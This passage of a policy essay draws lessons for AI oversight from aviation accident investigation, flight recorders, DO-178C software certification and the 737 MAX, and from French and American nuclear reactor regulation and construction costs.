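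French judicial authorities ran a separate inquiry. The separation encourages witnesses to talk. It also leaves the question of who failed in their duty to the court, so investigators who find a gap in training can ask how many other pilots have it, even if nobody broke a rule.

In the United States the NTSB has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, which is why it could criticize the FAA so freely after the Aloha accident. It can examine wreckage, copy records and issue subpoenas, and litigants can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But it can only recommend rules, not make them. The first American deadline for 25-hour recorders, set by Congress, came seven years after the NTSB asked for them. Anyone designing an AI equivalent of the NTSB would have to decide whether the power to recommend is enough.

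Investigators also need to hear about flights that nearly crashed. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

Partly in response, the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. In AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), Warren Randolph of the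 NTSB said that organizations also needed protection from enforcement before they would share their data.

Incident reporting has limits. Pilots choose what to report, so a rise in reports may mean more incidents or only more willingness to admit them. Reports also help only if somebody draws the right lesson from them. Before the Air France 447 accident, other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Airbus and Air France had decided to change the airspeed probes, and Air France modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. EASA had studied the incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory. According to BEA, crews in those incidents had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and nobody had acted on that pattern.

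### Investigations without a published report

Annex 13 can't make a government publish what its investigators find. Final reports are generally due within a year, but an official of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, said that they appear for only about half of the accidents that countries investigate under the annex, and that the figure was not improving. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reported his comments in November.

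The annex covers many accidents in which nobody dies, so this doesn't mean that half of all major crashes go unexplained, though some do. China has published no final report on the China Eastern crash of 2022. By mid-November 2026 India had published none on the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, and nobody could say when it would.

Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation told Reuters (in a report republished by Claims Journal) that investigating bodies usually blame a shortage of qualified staff. Some cases are also sensitive because investigators suspect someone brought the aircraft down deliberately. Whatever the reason, airlines elsewhere that fly the same type of aircraft lose the chance to learn from the accident.

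### Five properties of a useful recorder

Every aircraft needs a recorder, because nobody knows in advance which one will crash. In January 2020 a charter helicopter flew into a hillside in Calabasas, California, killing all nine people on board, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The helicopter had no voice or data recorder, and the rules didn't require either, so the NTSB had to reconstruct the pilot's confusion in cloud from radio calls and tracking data. Although the FAA's advisory committee objected to cameras in airliners, in 2025 it recommended sound and image recorders for all helicopters in charter service.

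The recorder must also cover an agreed list of parameters, and somebody has to keep the list up to date. On Air France 447 the equipment worked as required, but the rules did not require it to record the display that mattered most. Regulators can correct such an omission for every future aircraft at once, but only after an investigator has noticed it.

People should not be able to alter recordings of themselves. Flight recorders only partly meet this condition, because pilots can cut their power by pulling a circuit breaker. In December 1997, both recorders on SilkAir flight 185 stopped, several minutes apart, before the Boeing 737 dived into a river in Indonesia, killing 104 people. The NTSB believed a pilot had probably disabled them and crashed the aircraft deliberately. Indonesia's investigators said they could not determine the cause. Transcripts of AI agents have a related problem,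 because the agent writes part of the record.

The record has to survive the accident, and on Air France 447 the data in the armoured memory did. The aircraft also carried an unprotected recorder for the airline's own use. With help from a university physics laboratory, BEA found that the only promising part of that recorder's disk held one second of data in every hundred, and gave up on the disk.

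Overwriting can destroy a recording as completely as a crash can. On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but "there was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Under the airline's manual, the crew should have pulled the recorder's circuit breaker once the aircraft was secure. They didn't, and by the time mechanics came to do it, the two-hour loop had recorded over the whole flight.

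The NTSB found the cause despite the loss. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), concluded that four bolts had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft. But investigators couldn't determine why the captain and a flight attendant had been unable to reach each other over the intercom, and so whether the equipment, the procedures or the training needed to change. A more serious gap was in Boeing's records. Its workers had opened the door plug without creating the required removal record, which would have prompted an inspection when they closed it.

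Investigators have lost many recordings because the recorder overwrote them. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting airliners before climbing away. The recorder had erased its recording of the approach before the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was. The NTSB listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more.

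A severe crash cuts the power and stops the recording loop, but after a near miss the recorder keeps running and eventually records over the sound. Warren's design therefore works best for the worst accidents and badly for near misses, which investigators could learn from without a crash. A 25-hour recorder gives airlines more time to save the recording but doesn't remove the problem. On an aircraft powered up for twelve hours a day, the sound of a near miss would last about two days.

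Finally, independent investigators need a legal right to the record. Annex 13 gives that right first to the country where the aircraft came down, which may have a stake in the findings. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran led the investigation and held the recorders for six months before BEA read them in Paris. Pilots, by contrast, worry that too many people will hear the recordings. Unions told the FAA that 25-hour recordings would expose crews to discipline or prosecution over unrelated flights and might make them speak less freely in the cockpit. The FAA is not allowed to use the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's licence. But after an investigation it returns the recorder to its owner, usually the airline, and has no control over how the owner uses it.

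## Certified flight software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators use flight recorders to find out what an aircraft's computers did before a crash, but regulators have to judge the software before the aircraft carries passengers. They can't test it as Farnborough tested the Comet, by repeating a load until something breaks, because software doesn't wear out. A fault in a program is there from the first flight and stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it.

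Most developers of flight software follow DO-178C, a standard for developing and checking such software. RTCA published the current version in 2011, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way to comply with the regulations. Developers can propose another way, but those who choose the standard must follow every applicable part of it.

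### Five levels

Engineers first work out the worst that could happen to the aircraft if a piece of software stopped working or did something unintended. The severity of that outcome sets the software's level, from A to E, which determines how thoroughly developers must check it. The table combines figures from Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, and Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The figures are for DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, which DO-178C updated without rewriting.

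| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Code coverage required | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Statements, decisions, MC/DC | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | Statements, decisions | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Statements | 57 |
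| D | Minor | – | None | 28 |
| E | No effect | – | None | 0 |

The tolerated failure rates apply to the aircraft's functions, whatever causes the failure. The standard sets no failure rate for the software itself, but it requires software at higher levels to meet more objectives.

### Requirements, code and tests

Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents. Engineers start from what the aircraft needs the software to do, refine that into detailed software requirements, and write code to meet them. They must record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check each requirement. An inspector can then follow any requirement to its code and test results, or trace any piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

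Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Testers can't fill the gap with a test based on the code, because they would tend to assume that whatever the code does is correct.

Suppose a warning should sound if the landing gear is up (A) and the flaps are set for landing (B), or if a pilot presses a test button (C). In code, the rule is "(A and B) or C". Statement coverage requires only that every line run at least once. Decision coverage also requires the whole expression to be true at least once and false at least once. Two tests are enough for that. In the first, the gear is up, the flaps are set and the button is not pressed (TTF, for true, true, false). The second changes only the gear (FTF). But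 if a programmer forgot the flaps and the button and wrote just "A", the code would still pass both tests.

Level A software must also meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with three true-or-false conditions, they can do this with four of the eight possible combinations.

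| Test | Gear up (A) | Flaps set (B) | Button pressed (C) | Warning sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| FTF | No | Yes | No | No |
| TFF | Yes | No | No | No |
| TFT | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different outcomes, so this pair isolates A. TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFF and TFT isolate C. Code that checks just "A" would now fail TFF, because the warning would sound when it should be silent.

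A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ tests to cover every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions in Level A software from five aircraft systems. For 36 conditions, MC/DC might need only 37 tests, whereas testing every combination would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

Tests with full coverage can miss errors, so people still have to choose good tests. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)", the faulty program passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it too. The test button would then work only with the landing gear up, so a pilot who pressed it on the ground would hear nothing. A tester checking the requirement for the button would have tried it with the gear down.

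MC/DC also does little to catch wrong numbers in a program. If a function should switch on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy the criterion even if the programmer typed 25,000 instead. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at the threshold and just above and below it.

### One failure in a billion hours

The strictest rate in the table comes from a rough calculation. Rushby imagines 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, it has 100 such failures in total. To expect none of them in the life of the fleet, engineers must keep the probability of each below about one in a billion per flight hour.

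Fleets have since grown much larger. Five thousand aircraft on the same schedule would fly 15 million hours a year. If all 100 failures occurred at the permitted rate, the fleet would lose an aircraft to one of them about every eight months. Regulators have kept the figure anyway, as an aid to engineering judgement.

Nobody can show by testing alone that software fails less than once in a billion hours. If a program fails at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent, so T must be at least about 3/λ. With λ at one in a billion, testers need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 500 aircraft flying a combined 1.5 million hours a year would take 2,000 years to reach that total.

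Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed errors from a program one at a time. By their estimate, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the last error.

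So regulators judge how developers wrote and checked the software. It isn't obvious why this should work, since evidence that a program is correct is not a measurement of how often it fails. Rushby connects the two with a simple inequality:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Software is "imperfect" here if it could ever cause a safety failure, even one that its written requirements allow. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and demand extensive random testing to keep the second term below about one in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so safety depends entirely on the first term, which good development is supposed to make small.

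Rushby doubts that the overall failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours. Judging by recent incidents, he thinks it may be around one in ten million hours or worse. All the testing of a new aircraft might plausibly put the chance that imperfect software fails below one in 1,000. The standard would then only have to keep the chance that the software is imperfect to about one in 10,000, which is far more believable.

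It is also unclear which parts of the standard do the most good. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, MC/DC, though it also requires more independent checking. Andy German reported no significant difference between the two levels in the rate of anomalies found by static analysis, which examines code without running it. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C. They found that the experts who wrote the standard agreed that nearly all its objectives were needed but often disagreed about why.

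Rushby suggests that the good safety record is also partly due to experienced companies, thorough accident investigations, and aircraft that resemble each other and change slowly. An AI regulator would not gain those advantages by copying the paperwork.

### Correct software, wrong requirements

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. To prevent pilots from deploying the ground spoilers and reverse thrust in the air, the software used signals from the landing gear and wheels to check that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and the software, working exactly as its requirements specified, took about nine seconds to register a landing. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

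Rushby wrote, based on incident reports and anecdotal evidence, that essentially all flight software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Holloway and Graydon explain that the standard, DO-178C, can't prevent this because it takes the software's requirements and level from a separate safety assessment. If that assessment is wrong, developers can follow the standard faithfully and still build software that does the wrong thing.

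### How MCAS grew

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967. Under American rules, a manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply to amend the design's type certificate. The manufacturer must generally meet current standards for what it changes, but can follow older ones for areas the change doesn't affect, or where meeting current ones would be impractical. The FAA approved the MAX 8 as an amendment in March 2017 and let it keep an older style of cockpit warnings, without the modern system that sorts and ranks alerts for the crew.

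The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted higher and farther forward. When the wing met the air at a steep angle, the engine housings added lift and the nose tended to rise. The pilot's controls then felt lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

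Boeing first designed MCAS for extreme turns at high speed. It activated only when the aircraft had both a steep angle to the air and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed near a stall. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has to move farther to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force requirement, so MCAS now relied on the angle alone, measured by only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the pilot corrected the stabilizer with the trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later, so it could move the stabilizer much more than 2.5 degrees in total.

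Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within about three seconds. After expanding the system, Boeing decided the rating still held. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the alarms that a faulty sensor would also set off. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

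The rating mattered because certification rules do not allow a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had rated the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. In 2015 one of its engineers asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design. The version of MCAS on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker used two sensors.

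### Delegated certification

FAA staff did not check most of this themselves. The FAA has long authorized manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Rushby acknowledges that this can look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but notes that employees may know their systems better than outsiders do, and that using them puts more people to work on oversight. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing's in-house unit by November 2016.

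This went wrong partly because information about MCAS did not reach the people who needed it. An international panel led by Christopher Hart, a former chair of the NTSB, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its documents. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed didn't know that MCAS now worked at low speed, and agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

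Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator sessions for the MAX.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a repaired angle sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew eventually switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and flew on to Jakarta. The crew's written report did not mention that the stall warning had sounded throughout the flight or that they had switched off the motor. The following morning, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS activated more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

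Recorder data soon pointed to the sensor. Nine days after the crash the FAA issued an emergency order on how pilots should respond to repeated nose-down movements, but it did not name MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that without a design change the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

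On 10 March 2019 an angle sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after it left Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the order instructed, but at that speed they couldn't turn the stabilizer's wheel by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The NTSB and BEA agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the crew's performance.

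The Comet returned to service because nobody knew what had caused the first crash. In 2018 the FAA and Boeing knew within days which function was involved, and every MAX had it. They could warn the whole fleet at once, but they relied on the same assumption about pilots' reactions that had been used in the design. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so.

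Rushby wrote in 2011 that no one had attributed a passenger crash to software error. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, still report no commercial crash attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Their claim is true only if "failure" means departing from the requirements. In the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the MCAS software did what its requirements specified.

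Another piece of the MAX's software did depart from its requirements. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional gauge. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in a later update. The alert did not work on the Lion Air aircraft, and Indonesia's investigators listed this among the crash's contributing factors.

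### Repairs to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if their readings disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's direct command. The FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and the Act penalizes supervisors who interfere with those employees. The FAA can't delegate decisions on certain novel features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

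The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardized the criteria for assessing large airliners' systems, including flight controls. Three days later, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) described acceptable ways to comply with the central rule on equipment and systems.

Congress kept delegation in place. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganized its in-house unit to protect staff better, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it allowed the company to resume issuing some of these certificates.

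### Coverage in a neural network

If an AI developer applied DO-178C to a language model, there would be very little code for tests to cover. The program repeatedly multiplies lists of numbers by the weights and applies a few fixed functions, so almost every input runs through the same lines. Some models send each token through only some of their blocks of weights, which adds a few decisions, but a modest set of tests would cover all of those too.

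Even a tiny network can have full coverage and the wrong behaviour. With the right weights, the two-input unit from earlier, max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Testing it with both inputs on and then both off runs every line and takes the "max" both ways. If training had instead produced w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 0, the unit would pass the same two tests with the same full coverage while ignoring its second input. Coverage is more informative for flight software because it measures the branches of the code, where much of that software's behaviour lies, whereas much of a network's behaviour lies in the values of its weights and biases, where even MC/DC is weak.

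Testers could count a model's units instead of lines of code, and check that each unit switches on in some test. They still wouldn't know whether it switched on for the right reason, because nobody wrote down what it was for. Under DO-178C, engineers have to account for code that traces to no requirement, because it could contain an unintended function. None of a model's weights trace to a requirement, so under the same rule engineers would have to account for all of them.

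Developers can still write requirements for a model's overall behaviour and test against them, but they lose structural coverage, the second half of the method. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that tests based on requirements show that software does what its developers intended, while structural coverage helps to show that it does nothing else. For a model that might help an attacker or delete a user's files, checking for unintended behaviour is at least as important as checking for intended behaviour.

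AI testers have one advantage over aviation testers. Butler and Finelli noted that testing could establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely in service but can be tested quickly. Flight controls don't qualify, because they take in ten or more inputs a second. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so three billion test conversations would be expensive but conceivable. However, somebody would have to judge every answer, and the result would hold only if conversations with real users resembled the test conversations.

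Levy and Perl propose a certificate based on sampling. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and define the conditions in which the system will operate. Testers would then make small random changes to sample inputs, record how close the model came to a wrong answer, and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate without examining the model's internals.

Having a public authority choose the limit is better than letting each developer decide, but the calculation is less sound. It assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this is not always true. For very rare failures, testers would be extrapolating from common results to ones they have never seen, which Butler and Finelli warned against. The method also covers only random variation, not people deliberately looking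 for inputs that make the model fail. Aviation regulators are writing separate rules for machine learning.

DO-178C's methods still work on the ordinary software around a model. A program that controls an AI agent might allow an action if the user has approved it and the affected files have a backup, or if the action only reads data. That rule has the same form as the landing-gear warning, and testers can check it with the same four tests. Rushby recommends something similar for aircraft: a simple monitor that checks the main safety requirements during flight and signals other systems to ignore any component that violates them. The aircraft loses that component's function but avoids a dangerous malfunction. However, a monitor can only catch violations of the requirements it is given, and it is hard to list in advance everything an open-ended AI agent should be forbidden to do.

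### Makers that test themselves

Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's documentation and third-party validation as a model for AI. The 737 MAX casts doubt on how independent that validation is, because Boeing's own employees did much of it. But those employees acted for a regulator, which set the rules, could take decisions back, and could ground the aircraft. AI developers often write their own safety policies, design the tests, run them and decide whether the results are good enough. When outside evaluators take part, the developer usually hires them and can influence what they test and publish. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that providers of high-risk systems largely certify themselves even under the European Union's AI Act.

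*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies, with access to staff and to confidential information such as model internals, training processes and governance records. The auditors would look at each company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, and cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

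The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier developers. It recommends the second level, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

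An audit at the lowest level might well have missed the problem with MCAS, because the FAA's training group also relied on what Boeing told it. Two other parts of the proposal address that failure more directly, by requiring each finding to list its assumptions and lapse when one stops being true, and by requiring a new review after a major change. The assessment of MCAS, which assumed the function could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, would then have expired when Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

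Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. Part of their job would be to check whether a company follows its own safety policy, but an auditor who did only that could repeat the mistake made with MCAS by confirming that a developer had met the wrong requirements.

Auditors need protection from commercial pressure too, particularly if the companies they examine pay them. The proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also suggests an oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of American public companies, with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation.

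## French and American reactors: one design or many

Almost every airliner belongs to a fleet of near-identical aircraft, so aviation offers little evidence of how inspectors would manage if each aircraft were different. Nuclear power allows a better comparison. France and the United States both rely mainly on the pressurized water reactor, in which high-pressure water carries heat from the fuel to a second circuit, where water boils to drive a turbine. France built long series of reactors of the same design, while American utilities mostly built one-off plants.

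In 1974 the French government decided to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. The state utility, EDF, ordered reactors in batches from one manufacturer, Framatome, which at first worked under licence from the American company Westinghouse. A map from ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator until a 2025 merger, shows 56 reactors of five series at 18 sites. One reactor of a newer type, the EPR, has since been added.

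| Series | Power of each reactor | Reactors in service | First of the series on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 MW | 4 (two more closed in 2020) | 1977 |
| CPY | 900 MW | 28 | 1980 |
| P4 | 1,300 MW | 8 | 1984 |
| P'4 | 1,300 MW | 12 | 1986 |
| N4 | 1,450 MW | 4 | 1996 |
| EPR | 1,600 MW | 1 | 2024 |

The United States had 94 reactors in operation when its newest, Vogtle 4 in Georgia, entered service in 2024. Westinghouse had supplied 48 of them, General Electric 31, Combustion Engineering ten, and Babcock & Wilcox five. The plants differ in more than their reactors, because the manufacturer usually supplied only the reactor and its main cooling system. Each utility hired its own engineering firm for the rest, including the buildings, emergency power and much of the piping. In the 1970s several utilities agreed to share one complete plant design, called SNUPPS, but they finished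 only two plants, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas.

### Reviews, training, spares and experience

French regulators review every reactor every ten years, first settling the questions common to a whole series and then examining what is particular to each reactor. In February 2021 the regulator ASN finished the common part of the fourth review for all 32 of the 900 MW reactors at once. American regulators can reuse some of their analysis between plants with the same type of reactor, but they have to check how each plant's own pipes, cables and pumps affect the result.

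An American operator's licence is valid only for the plant it names, and each plant needs access to a simulator that behaves like its own control room. In France, EDF can write procedures and training for a whole series of reactors, so an operator who moves to another plant in the series has less to relearn.

EDF can also keep one stock of a given pump or valve for many reactors. American utilities gained part of this benefit after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when they set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix with portable pumps and generators for emergencies. They agreed on standard connections so that the same equipment would work at any plant, whatever its reactor design.

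Experience at one plant is most useful at others of the same design, provided somebody passes it on. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Ohio. Because of a misleading water-level reading, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same sequence began at another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor was near full power. The operators took more than two hours to shut off the leak, and about half the core melted.

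American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares incident reports among them. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) attributes the safe operation of today's reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, training and oversight. Most of that is possible without identical reactors, but plants need to describe their incidents in terms that others can use.

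### Approving a reactor design once

Under the older American rules, known as Part 50, a utility needed one permit to build a plant and later a separate licence to operate it. The utility could begin construction with much of the design unfinished and then fail to get the licence. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island spent more than $5 billion on a finished reactor that never entered commercial service, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan.

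In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, added Part 52 to its rules. Part 52 lets a company submit a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. The NRC reviews the design and, if it approves, writes it into federal regulations, a step called design certification. Opponents of a particular plant then can't use its licensing hearing to reopen design questions the NRC has already settled, and the NRC can change the design only on limited grounds, such as protecting public health.

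The certified design assumes limits on site conditions, including the strongest earthquake and the highest wind. A utility must show that its site falls within these limits and add its own emergency plan and staffing. It then receives a combined licence to build and operate the plant, but it may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant satisfies a list of checks called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each item consists of a design requirement, a way to check it and a criterion for passing. For instance, if the design requires a tank to drain into the reactor under gravity, the operator tests the installed pipes, and their resistance to the flow must fall within a stated range.

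Vogtle 3 and 4 were the first reactors to complete this process. They are AP1000s, a Westinghouse design that relies on gravity and natural circulation to cool the fuel after an accident. Westinghouse applied for certification in 2002 and received it in 2006. The NRC approved a substantial revision in December 2011 and licensed both Vogtle units two months later. The operator, Southern Nuclear, had to complete 398 ITAAC for unit 3 and 364 for unit 4. The NRC cleared unit 3 to load fuel in August 2022 and unit 4 in July 2023.

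These checks were needed even though the NRC had approved the drawings. In 2021 its inspectors found that workers had installed some safety-related cables at unit 3 too close together, so a single fire might damage both a piece of equipment and its backup. Southern had to correct this before it could load fuel. The inspectors could judge the cables quickly because the approved design specified how far apart they should be.

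The plant was hard to build even with a certified design. The NRC had approved the safety design, but engineers still had to produce many of the detailed construction drawings, and Southern needed more than 150 licence amendments as the work proceeded. In 2012 the builders had to stop work on the foundation of unit 3 because its reinforcing steel did not match the certified design. Each unit entered service about seven years late, and the cost of the pair rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a second, half-built pair of AP1000s.

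### What the cost studies found

Economists have used the two fleets to test whether standardization makes reactors cheaper. The best-known negative answer is Grubler's *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010). EDF hadn't published the cost of each reactor, so Grubler estimated it from the utility's yearly investment. He found what he called "negative learning", concluding that the real cost per kilowatt had more than tripled between the first reactors and the last, even though France had one buyer, one main manufacturer and a steady programme.

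France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published EDF's actual construction costs in 2012, and they had risen much less. In 2010 euros, the first plant, Fessenheim, cost 1.07 million per megawatt, and the most expensive, the N4 pair at Chooz, cost 2.06 million. The next N4 pair, at Civaux, cost 1.37 million. EDF kept introducing new series of reactors, and *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) used these figures to show that costs tended to fall as EDF repeated a model and to rise when it moved to a larger one.

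In *Nuclear Reactors' Construction Costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) compared French and American reactors, accounting for how delay and cost affect each other. They found two benefits from standardization. Builders finished reactors sooner when those under construction at the same time were less varied, which cut costs. Repeating a model also cut costs when the same engineering firm was in charge, but a different firm using the same design did not gain significantly from the first firm's experience. This helps to explain why a certified design helped Vogtle's builders so little.

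*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs climbed steeply from the late 1960s, French costs rose mildly, and South Korean costs fell as the country repeated its designs. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected the following year that the Korean figures came from the industry and had not been independently audited. They also pointed out that the study calculated costs as though each plant were built overnight, which leaves out the interest that accumulates during long delays. These objections weaken the Korean example but not the comparison between successive French reactors of the same model, which rests on audited accounts.

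A country can also standardize too soon. *Standardization, Diversity and Learning* (David and Rothwell, 1996) models the choice between building many copies of one design and trying several designs first. Engineers get better at building a design they repeat, but trying several shows which is best, at greater expense. France avoided much of that expense because American companies had already tried out the basic reactor.

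Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, found that French operators learned more from each other's reactors than American operators did, and credited standard designs and the grouping of several units at one site. Yet American reactors now produce more than 90 per cent of what they would at continuous full power, and French reactors around 70 per cent. Part of the gap is deliberate, since France has so much nuclear power that it turns reactors down when demand is low. But American plants also improved substantially without becoming more alike. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that output rose by about 10 per cent after states opened their electricity markets and a few companies bought many of the plants, mainly because reactors under the new owners shut down less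 often and for less time.

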